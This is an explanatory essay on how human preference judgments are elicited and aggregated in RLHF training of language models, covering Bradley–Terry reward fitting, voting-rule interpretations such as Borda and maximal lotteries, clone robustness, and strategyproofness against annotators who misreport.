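# Getting honest preference reports and matching what a population wants when training language models

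## How people's judgments become a trained model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, in a stage called pre-training. After pre-training alone, it continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely, which can be abusive, false or useless to the person asking. To turn it into an assistant, developers ask people to judge samples of its output and then adjust it towards what those people preferred. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes as currently the dominant technique.

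Annotators, also called labelers, raters or workers, are the people who do the judging. The population is the group whose preferences the finished model should match, and the annotators may not be a fair sample of it. The process can fail in two ways. Annotators may misreport their preferences, out of haste or because they hope to push the model their way. Even if they report honestly, training may combine their reports into a model that most of the population would not have chosen. Each failure has remedies, but some remedies for one make the other worse.

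### From comparisons to a policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT is old by the standards of the field, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in unusual detail. The researchers began with GPT-3, a pre-trained model, and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, whom they chose with a screening test. The prompts (the texts to which a model responds) came mainly from OpenAI's customers. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 of them, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which produced the starting model.

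For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine responses yields 36. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. Contractors who judged the same items agreed about 73% of the time.

The next step turns these choices into a score for every possible response, including responses that no annotator ever saw. It rests on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying reward $r(x,y)$, a number that is higher for better responses. The probability that an annotator picks response $y_1$ over response $y_2$ is then

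$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

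Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them. They take a neural network $r_\theta$, the reward model, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$, and look for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

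$D$ is the collection of comparisons, $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose, $y^-$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 higher than the rejected one, that comparison adds only about 0.13 to the loss before averaging. If it scores the chosen response 2 lower, the comparison adds about 2.13, and training moves the weights to correct the error. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the differences between rewards.

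Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose response A over response B. For this pair alone, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores A about 0.85 higher than B, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is roughly 0.7. The same gap would result if all 100 mildly preferred A and some chose B by mistake, or if 70 strongly preferred A and 30 strongly disliked it. The formula is usually read the first way, with disagreement treated as noise around one shared standard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that where people really disagree, fitting the reward model combines their preferences, and in an idealized setting it ranks responses by Borda score (the probability that a random person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative).

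With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model itself, now regarded as a policy: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. They look for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

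The first term is the average reward for the policy's responses to a collection of prompts $X$. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from the new policy. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those the annotators judged, and without a penalty the policy may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

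For a given reward model, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

A response's new probability is proportional ($\propto$) to its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The weight $\beta$ matters a good deal for anyone in a minority. If responses A and B are the only two and the starting model gives them equal probability, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy gives A about 70% of the time and B about 30%, which happens to match the annotators' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the answer that three people in ten wanted. Halpern and colleagues warn that, because of this effect, an error in combining preferences that looks minor in the reward model can become large once the policy trains against it.

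Developers approach this best policy by trial and adjustment. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm slightly changes the policy's weights. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this stage, so their contractors' choices, including careless ones, affected the policy through the reward model. The results were good enough to make the method standard. Their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues proposed an alternative, direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

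### Two requirements

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask questions about this procedure, including how developers combine people's judgments and how those judgments relate to what people actually prefer. These two questions are separate, and each has its own requirement.

Truthful elicitation means that each report matches the preference the annotator actually has. Because people choose with some randomness, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines truthfulness in terms of probabilities. A truthful annotator chooses with the probabilities given by their own reward function, which allows for occasional mistakes, while a strategic annotator chooses as if they had a different reward function. Faithful aggregation means that the policy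 matches what the population wants.

Truthful elicitation and good aggregation can each occur without the other. Suppose three colleagues share an office thermostat. Ida would like 18 degrees, Tom 21 and Ruth 24. Each writes a number on a slip of paper, but Ruth, who has been there longest, always gets her way. Nobody gains by lying, since Ruth gets exactly what she writes and the other two slips are ignored. Elicitation is therefore truthful, but aggregation is poor, because the thermostat is set to 24, which is three degrees too warm for Tom and six too warm for Ida.

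Now suppose the rule is to average the slips. Ida writes 12 to pull the average down, and Ruth writes 30 to pull it up. The result is 21, the same as three honest slips would have given. The setting is a fair compromise even though two of the three reports are false, but only because the two exaggerations happened to cancel out. If Ida alone had exaggerated, the average would have been 19, close to what she wanted but further from what the others wanted.

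Even if annotators report their preferences honestly and a sensible rule combines them, the result can fail to match what the population wants if the annotators don't represent it. If ten other people share the same heating and want 19 degrees, a perfect compromise among the three who voted is still the wrong temperature. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that their annotators are representative of the population. Ouyang and colleagues made no such claim about their contractors, most of whom were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

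### Workers and stakeholders

An annotator's reasons for reporting dishonestly depend on what they want, and researchers consider two rather different kinds of annotator.

One kind of annotator is the hired worker, who cares about pay and effort. This worker has little interest in how the model will behave and some interest in finishing early, and may therefore answer too hastily. The experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) used incentives suited to such a worker. Each annotator received a base payment for nine tasks. Two of these were gold questions, whose answers the designer had fixed in advance, and annotators earned a bonus for getting both right.

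The other is the stakeholder, who cares how the model will behave. A stakeholder may read every response carefully and then exaggerate their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine annotators who systematically misreport so that the model will favor their own views. A stakeholder can also be an organization. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider hospitals in one city, or departments of one company, that share a model and the cost of training it.

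A cure for one may do nothing for the other. Give the hurried worker a rule under which lying brings no advantage, and he will click as fast as before, because he never cared about the outcome and careful reading still takes time. Pay the stakeholder for correct answers to gold questions, and she can answer any that she recognizes correctly while slanting the rest; besides, a question of taste has no correct answer to check. Real annotators can be a mixture of both. (Coyne's division of annotators into deputies of the designers, sources of evidence and representatives of the public is a different one, since it concerns the standing of their judgments.)

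### Mechanisms and the main positions

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns reports into an outcome, and possibly into payments. Economists judge a mechanism by how people would behave under it. The office's averaging rule is a mechanism, and so is an auction. In RLHF, the reports are comparisons or reward functions, and the outcome is a policy. Sun and colleagues describe a mechanism as a training rule together with a payment rule, both of which the developer announces beforehand. Setting every payment to zero gives ordinary training.

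A mechanism is strategyproof, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, for every annotator $i$,

$$U_i\big(f(t_i,\, m_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; U_i\big(f(m_i,\, m_{-i})\big).$$

Here $f$ is the mechanism, $t_i$ is annotator $i$'s truthful report, $m_i$ is any other report they might make, and $m_{-i}$ is everyone else's reports, truthful or not. $U_i$ is how much annotator $i$ values the outcome, minus any payment. The inequality must hold for every possible combination of reports and every possible true preference, so annotators don't need to guess what others will report. Letting Ruth decide meets this condition, but averaging doesn't, as Ida found. Taking the middle slip also meets it if each person only wants the setting to be as close as possible to their own preference. The middle slip is 21 whether Ida writes 12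 or her honest 18. Conitzer and colleagues make the same point about annotators who rate a response on a scale from 0 to 10.

Strategyproofness by itself says nothing about whether the outcome is any good, and for that the usual yardstick is social welfare, the sum or average, over people, of how much each values the policy:

$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i(\pi).$$

There are $k$ people, and $V_i(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns according to person $i$'s reward function. In the office, if each degree away from a person's wish subtracts one point, a setting of 21 loses six points in total and a setting of 24 loses nine. The formula needs a common scale, since otherwise someone whose rewards are large numbers would count for more than everyone else. Sun and colleagues set one by requiring each group's rewards to be non-negative and either to add up to 1 or to have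 a maximum of 1. The choice of scale can affect the result. Under the first convention, a group with one strong wish can put all its weight on that wish, while a group with many wishes must divide its weight among them.

Choosing the policy with the highest welfare gives annotators an incentive to exaggerate their preferences. A strategyproof method removes this incentive but can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ annotators achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case.

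Researchers have proposed several responses to this conflict. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to treat combining judgments as a vote and to choose the voting rule using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Kleine Buening and colleagues would change the training rule so that an annotator gains little or nothing by misreporting. Sun and colleagues keep a rule that maximizes welfare and charge each group for its influence on the model. *Golden Questions* belongs to a line of research on paying annotators for honest and careful answers. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, rejects the premise that one policy must serve everybody and proposes that models learn each user's preferences within safety limits that apply to everyone.

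## The case for trusting reports and choosing the voting rule with care

When annotators disagree, a developer who wants one score per response has to combine their judgments, and any method of doing so is in effect a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose that rule openly, and they describe present practice as "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Halpern and colleagues add that treating disagreement as noise makes a decision about whose preferences to override look like a technical detail.

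The decision matters because respectable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority in each pairing. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

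The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, no rule for combining rankings can always meet two modest-looking conditions unless it copies one person's ranking. The first is unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must too. The second is that the collective order of A and B may depend only on how people order A and B, not on what they think of C. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that the second condition should be relaxed, which leaves many rules to choose from.

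They also sketch two ways a developer could apply a chosen voting rule. In the first, a jury of annotators ranks the responses to each prompt, a stated voting rule merges their rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. In the second, a model learns to predict how an annotator with given characteristics would rate a response, and the developer uses it to simulate the ratings of a representative sample of people, then combines those ratings. In both, the voting rule is a separate part that outsiders can inspect and developers can replace.

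### The rule that ordinary training applies

Under idealized conditions, ordinary RLHF applies the Borda count. To see why, fix one prompt and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of the population that prefers response $y$ to response $z$, counting a tie as half. Suppose that there are enough comparisons to reveal these shares exactly, and that the reward model is unrestricted, so that each response can have any score regardless of the others. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

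$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

Consider what happens when the score of one response $y$ goes up slightly. Wherever people chose $y$ over $z$, the loss falls at the rate $1-\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. Wherever they chose $z$, it rises at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$. Weighting the two by how often each happens gives $-P(1-\sigma)+(1-P)\sigma$, which simplifies to $\sigma-P$. The derivative of the whole loss is therefore

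$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\big].$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response. If $r^*$ denotes the fitted rewards, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\big].$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for $y$. The right side is the same increasing function of $r^*(y)$ for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The fit reproduces every response's average win rate, but it may get a particular pairing wrong.

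The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, and so did Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the modern form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought it to RLHF, where the comparisons come from people with different preferences and the reward model has no information about who made each one. They also added a small penalty on large rewards, because the loss sometimes has no minimum. For example, if one response wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss.

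Real training meets these conditions only roughly. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that developers may oversample long or controversial responses when they build comparisons, which changes the implicit voting rule. It also says that direct preference optimization raises each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score. This claim is too strong, because the equation above determines only the order of the responses.

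### Sixty against forty

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the developer pairs the responses uniformly, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so its Borda score, the average of these win rates, is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so it scores 0.7. C scores 0.2. B has the highest score, although a majority of annotators rank A first.

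Solving the equations for this case gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's, and A a reward about 1.24 higher than C's. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, even though 60% prefer A to B. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy produces B about 21 times as often as A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents the same case with five people choosing among colors and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

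B's victory is defensible, though, because everybody ranks B first or second, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favors compromises that no group strongly objects to, and they note the standard criticism that it therefore favors bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could be one reason trained models can feel like "the safe average". Whether B is better described as a compromise or a bland answer depends on how strongly each side feels, which the comparisons don't record.

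The Borda rule does not reliably protect minorities either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on getting into college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

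Developers can switch to a different voting rule without changing the loss by first taking a majority vote on each pair and recording only the winner. Every $P(y \succ z)$ is then 1 or 0, and the average on the left side of the equation becomes the share of rivals that a response beats by majority. Ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win is the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats both rivals and B beats only C, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems take majority votes in this way, on the view that minority labels are noise. Developers who do this to clean the data can also change which response wins.

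This explains a disagreement in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training with a reward model to finding a Copeland winner. That comparison holds for majority labels but not for raw ones. Hiring one annotator per comparison, as Ouyang and colleagues usually did, also produces labels of 1 or 0. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities with such labels. But one annotator's label can differ from the majority's. An annotator drawn at random from the example would choose B over A 40% of the time.

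Now suppose some of A's supporters lie, reporting A, C, B instead of A, B, C. If a share $s$ of all annotators lie this way, B beats C with probability $1-s$, and B's Borda score falls to $0.7 - s/2$. A's score stays at 0.6, so A wins once more than a fifth of all annotators, or a third of A's supporters, lie. The lie also raises C's score, but not above 0.5.

Under ordinary training, a group too small to change the ranking can still gain by misreporting, because the policy depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as their order. With $\beta = 0.1$, the honest reports give A a probability of about 4.5%. If one annotator in ten reports A, C, B, that rises to about 19%. Under majority labels, the same lie gains nothing because A has already won.

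### Near-duplicates

Whether A or B ranks higher in the example depends on which other responses the developer included. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Suppose C stays, but the language model that writes the candidates also produces three paraphrases of A, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of A. There are now six responses. Each version of A wins 54% of its comparisons on average, while B wins only 52%, because most of its opponents are now versions of A. A now leads, although no annotator has changed their mind. Adding a paraphrase of C to the original three responses would instead have doubled B's lead over A.

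Social choice theorists call such near-copies clones. A language model tends to produce many wordings of a few basic answers, so clones are much more common in RLHF than in elections. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define robustness to clones in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. When a developer adds a response close enough to an existing one, the two must receive nearly equal rewards, and the rewards of the existing responses must barely change. They prove that standard reward fitting doesn't meet this requirement.

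Their remedy gives crowded responses less weight. It represents each possible response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A candidate response's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Four versions of A would then share roughly the weight that a single version had. The method is robust to clones. In an experiment with one prompt and language models in place of annotators, adding clones changed its rewards much less than those of the standard fit.

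The guarantee assumes that people feel much the same about similar responses. That is reasonable when two responses differ by one adjective but doubtful when one of them adds a "not". Developers no longer have to look for duplicates, but they do have to decide which responses count as similar.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit gives it the higher reward. Anyone who ranks the worse response above a third response must also rank the better one above that third one, so the better one has the higher Borda score. But real reward models are restricted, because they must score responses that no annotator has seen and so compute every score from the same set of weights.

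In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that fitting this model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can make it rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator.

A version of their construction needs two features, say detail and accuracy. Response $a$ has 2 units of detail and 1 of accuracy, $b$ has 1 of each, and $c$ has none of either. Sixty percent of annotators like detail and care three times as much about accuracy, so they rank the responses $a$, $b$, $c$. The other 40% dislike detail and are indifferent to accuracy, so they rank them $c$, $b$, $a$. By symmetry, the fit puts the reward of $b$ halfway between those of $a$ and $c$. Since $b$ is also halfway between them in detail, detail alone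 accounts for all three rewards. The fitted weight is about 0.27 on detail and zero on accuracy.

Now add a slightly altered copy of each response. The copies of $a$ and $b$ have a little less detail. The copy of $c$ also has a little less detail, and it gains half as much accuracy as it loses in detail. Everyone prefers this copy to $c$: the 60% because the accuracy is worth more to them than the lost detail, the 40% because they are glad to be rid of the detail. If the changes are small enough, they hardly affect the fitted weights. The reward model still likes detail and is nearly blind to accuracy, so it scores the copy below $c$. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the original proof contains a wrong weight, which can be corrected. Caring three times as much about accuracy is one choice that works.)

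A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the reversal can still happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. They compare the problem to a limited budget. When annotators disagree, large rewards increase the loss, so the fit uses them for the kinds of difference that are largest or come up most often. A unanimous preference about a small, rare difference may not be reflected in the reward at all.

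Complete agreement is rare among many annotators, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result to training in which the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that does better than another on all three should never receive a lower reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for linear rewards and under further assumptions, the problem disappears if the differences between compared responses are equally large and spread evenly over every direction, so choosing the data is part of the remedy. Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the reward to majority labels. The fitted reward then agrees with every majority preference whenever some linear reward can, but they proved that no linear rule that uses only majority winners will always respect unanimous preferences. Their own rule fills a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response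 with the most majority wins, chosen from those that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference.

These results prove that reversals are possible but don't show how common they are. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical, and Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the features along with the weights, which the linear model leaves out. Nasipuri and colleagues offer some evidence from real data. They fitted a linear reward with a method that penalizes violations of unanimous and majority preferences, and on a dataset of human deliberation it produced 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. Violations evidently occur with linear rewards in practice, though the count includes violations of majority preferences, which are much easier to violate than unanimous ones.

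### Lotteries and the worst-off group

When majorities run in a circle, as they do among the 23 voters, any single ranking must overrule one of them. A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing a probability for each response. Let $M(y,z) = P(y\succ z) - P(z\succ y)$ be the margin by which people prefer $y$ to $z$. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;z\sim q}\big[M(y,z)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

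If one response is drawn from $p$ and another from any rival lottery, including one that always picks the same response, people on average prefer the one from $p$ at least as often as the other. Such a lottery always exists. It is an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player names a response and the payoff is the margin by which voters prefer one to the other. For the 23 voters, this lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

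Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to a whole policy. It drops the reward model and works from the probability that people prefer one response to another. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to a response from $\pi'$. Training looks for

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

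the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. In practice the policy plays against versions of itself, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For one prompt with a limited set of responses and no penalty, the result is exactly the maximal lottery.

Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, although Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can. They also report that when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, essentially no rule using the same anonymous comparisons has lower worst-case distortion than a maximal lottery. But the lottery doesn't necessarily share probability fairly between groups, because it randomizes only when no response beats all the others. In the 60/40 example, A beats both rivals, so the lottery always picks A and 40% of people always get their last choice.

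MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks after such groups directly. It fits a separate reward function $r_g$ for each group $g$ and trains one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big],$$

again with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose A's supporters value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. Always answering A gives the highest average, 0.6, but leaves B's supporters with nothing. Leaving the penalty aside, the max-min policy gives A about 47% of the time and B about 53%, so that each group gets about 0.53.

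Group size does not affect this calculation. The policy would be the same if B's supporters were 4% of the population instead of 40%, and people will disagree strongly about whether that is desirable. The objective also requires comparing one group's rewards with another's. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so the developer's choice of zero point can determine which group counts as worst off.

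### Honesty as a separate problem

Most of this research assumes that annotators report truthfully. Ge and colleagues take as input the rankings that people's preferences imply. Procaccia and colleagues assume that annotators answer from their true rewards, with random errors. Halpern and colleagues treat labels as samples of what the population prefers. The assumption of truthfulness is sensible because it isolates the effects of the voting rule. A developer who made every annotator truthful would still have to deal with the problems caused by clones and reversed unanimous preferences.

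Siththaranjan and colleagues present the incentive problem as a key implication of the Borda theorem. Conitzer and colleagues accept that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. They suggest that people may have less reason to misreport when they don't know what others will report or which rule will combine the answers. This describes many hired annotators fairly well. But Conitzer and colleagues decline to rely on such ignorance, comparing that to keeping a computer system secure by keeping its workings secret.

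A lottery can also reward misreporting. Among the 23 voters, the two who rank the alternatives C, B, A can report C, A, B instead. This widens A's majority over B, which raises the maximal lottery's probability of choosing C, their favorite, from 1/11 to 1/3 and lowers its probability of choosing A, their least favorite, from 3/11 to 1/5. The two voters therefore gain no matter how strongly they prefer one alternative to another.

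For hired workers with no stake in the model, it is reasonable to assume honesty when choosing a voting rule and to deal with carelessness separately. For stakeholders, honesty and the choice of rule are harder to separate, because the rule determines which lies would help them. A's supporters could gain by lying under the Borda rule but had no reason to lie under majority labels.

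## The case for rules under which lying does not pay

When some annotators have a stake in how a model behaves, its developer can look for a training rule under which they gain nothing by lying. Under such a rule, honest annotators lose nothing to skilled liars. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied what a developer can achieve with the training rule alone, because they think paying annotators to be honest is often impractical.

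Their model has $k$ annotators, each of whom answers $n$ comparisons that the developer has fixed in advance. Rewards are linear, as in the simple reward model that Ge and colleagues studied. Annotator $i$ values response $y$ to prompt $x$ at a weighted sum of its $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$:

$$r_i(x,y) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(x,y)\rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_{i,j}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

The developer knows the features but has to learn the weights $\theta_i$. A strategic annotator picks false weights and answers every comparison using the Bradley–Terry probabilities those weights imply. Annotators want a policy that earns them high rewards, and care about the estimated weights only because they determine the policy. The developer wants the policy with the highest average welfare.

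### What one annotator can do

Imagine a developer who estimates each annotator's weights separately and then picks the response with the highest total reward. Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, comes down to this when data are plentiful. Kleine Buening and colleagues need only two annotators and two responses to show that it rewards lying:

| | Response A | Response B |
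|---|---|---|
| Features | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 0) |
| Value to annotator 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Value to annotator 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value to annotator 1 under false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total the developer sees after the lie | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both annotators are honest, the developer picks A. Annotator 1 would rather have B. She cares only about the first feature, but she halves A's reported total by pretending to dislike the second just as strongly. The developer then picks B, which raises her reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and leaves annotator 2 with a reward of 0. Total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4.

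The developer could hardly detect the lie from her answers, since she chooses B over A 56% of the time when honest and 68% when lying. The developer could try rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, so that nobody gains by reporting larger numbers. Her false weights would shrink to about (0.71, −0.71), but B would still win by 0.53 to 0.5. The same false weights also work against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, if annotator 2 cares equally about both features.

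A lie can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten annotators each give the first of three features a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about the second, with a weight of 1. Response A has almost one unit of the first feature and nothing else. Response B has 0.01 units of the second and almost one unit of the third, which nobody cares about. Honest reports give A a total of nearly 1 and B a total of 0.01. Now the eleventh annotator claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1. B has very slightly more of the third feature than A has of the first, so B's reported total is now slightly higher than A's. The developer picks B, which gains the eleventh annotator 0.01 but reduces true total welfare from nearly 1 to 0.01.

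Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude from this construction that a single strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. The construction relies on ten people with mild preferences and a developer who accepts strong claims from anybody. Rescaling the weights would defeat this particular lie, because ten full-strength preferences would then count against one. The proof also adds up welfare, whereas the rest of their analysis averages it. With averages, the amount of welfare lost shrinks as more annotators join, but the share lost stays close to 100%.

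### Why honesty can cost so much

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the response that beats every other by majority whenever one exists. These rules may leave fewer opportunities for lying. The worst-case limit of $1/k$ of the best possible welfare applies only to rules that remove all of them.

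Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that limit by turning elections into training problems. For any election with $k$ voters, they treat each candidate as a possible response to a single prompt. Each response has its own feature, so an annotator's weights can assign it any reward. Each voter becomes an annotator whose reward is 1 for their favorite, very slightly less for their second choice and almost 0 for everything else. Any training method can then be used as a voting rule by converting the ballots into rewards, running the method and electing the response it selects. If annotators can't gain by lying under the training method, voters can't gain by lying under the voting rule.

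Few voting rules are strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever get a result they prefer by lying about their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, applies to rules that always name a single winner. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three candidates can win, then one fixed voter decides every election.

A strategyproof method that always picks one response must therefore either follow one annotator's ranking or choose from the same two responses whatever people report. The first kind does badly when its annotator ranks A first and B second while everyone else ranks B first and A last. It picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth almost $k$. The second kind does badly when everyone ranks both responses near the bottom, because welfare is then close to zero.

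Randomizing is fairer but doesn't escape the bound. Under a rule called random dictatorship, a developer draws one annotator by lot and does what that person wants. The rule is strategyproof because lying can only hurt an annotator who is drawn and has no effect otherwise. Suppose ten colleagues choose a place for lunch this way. Each values a different favorite at 1, a shared second choice at almost 1, and every other place at 0. The draw sends them to one person's favorite, for a total value of 1, when the shared second choice would have given them almost 10.

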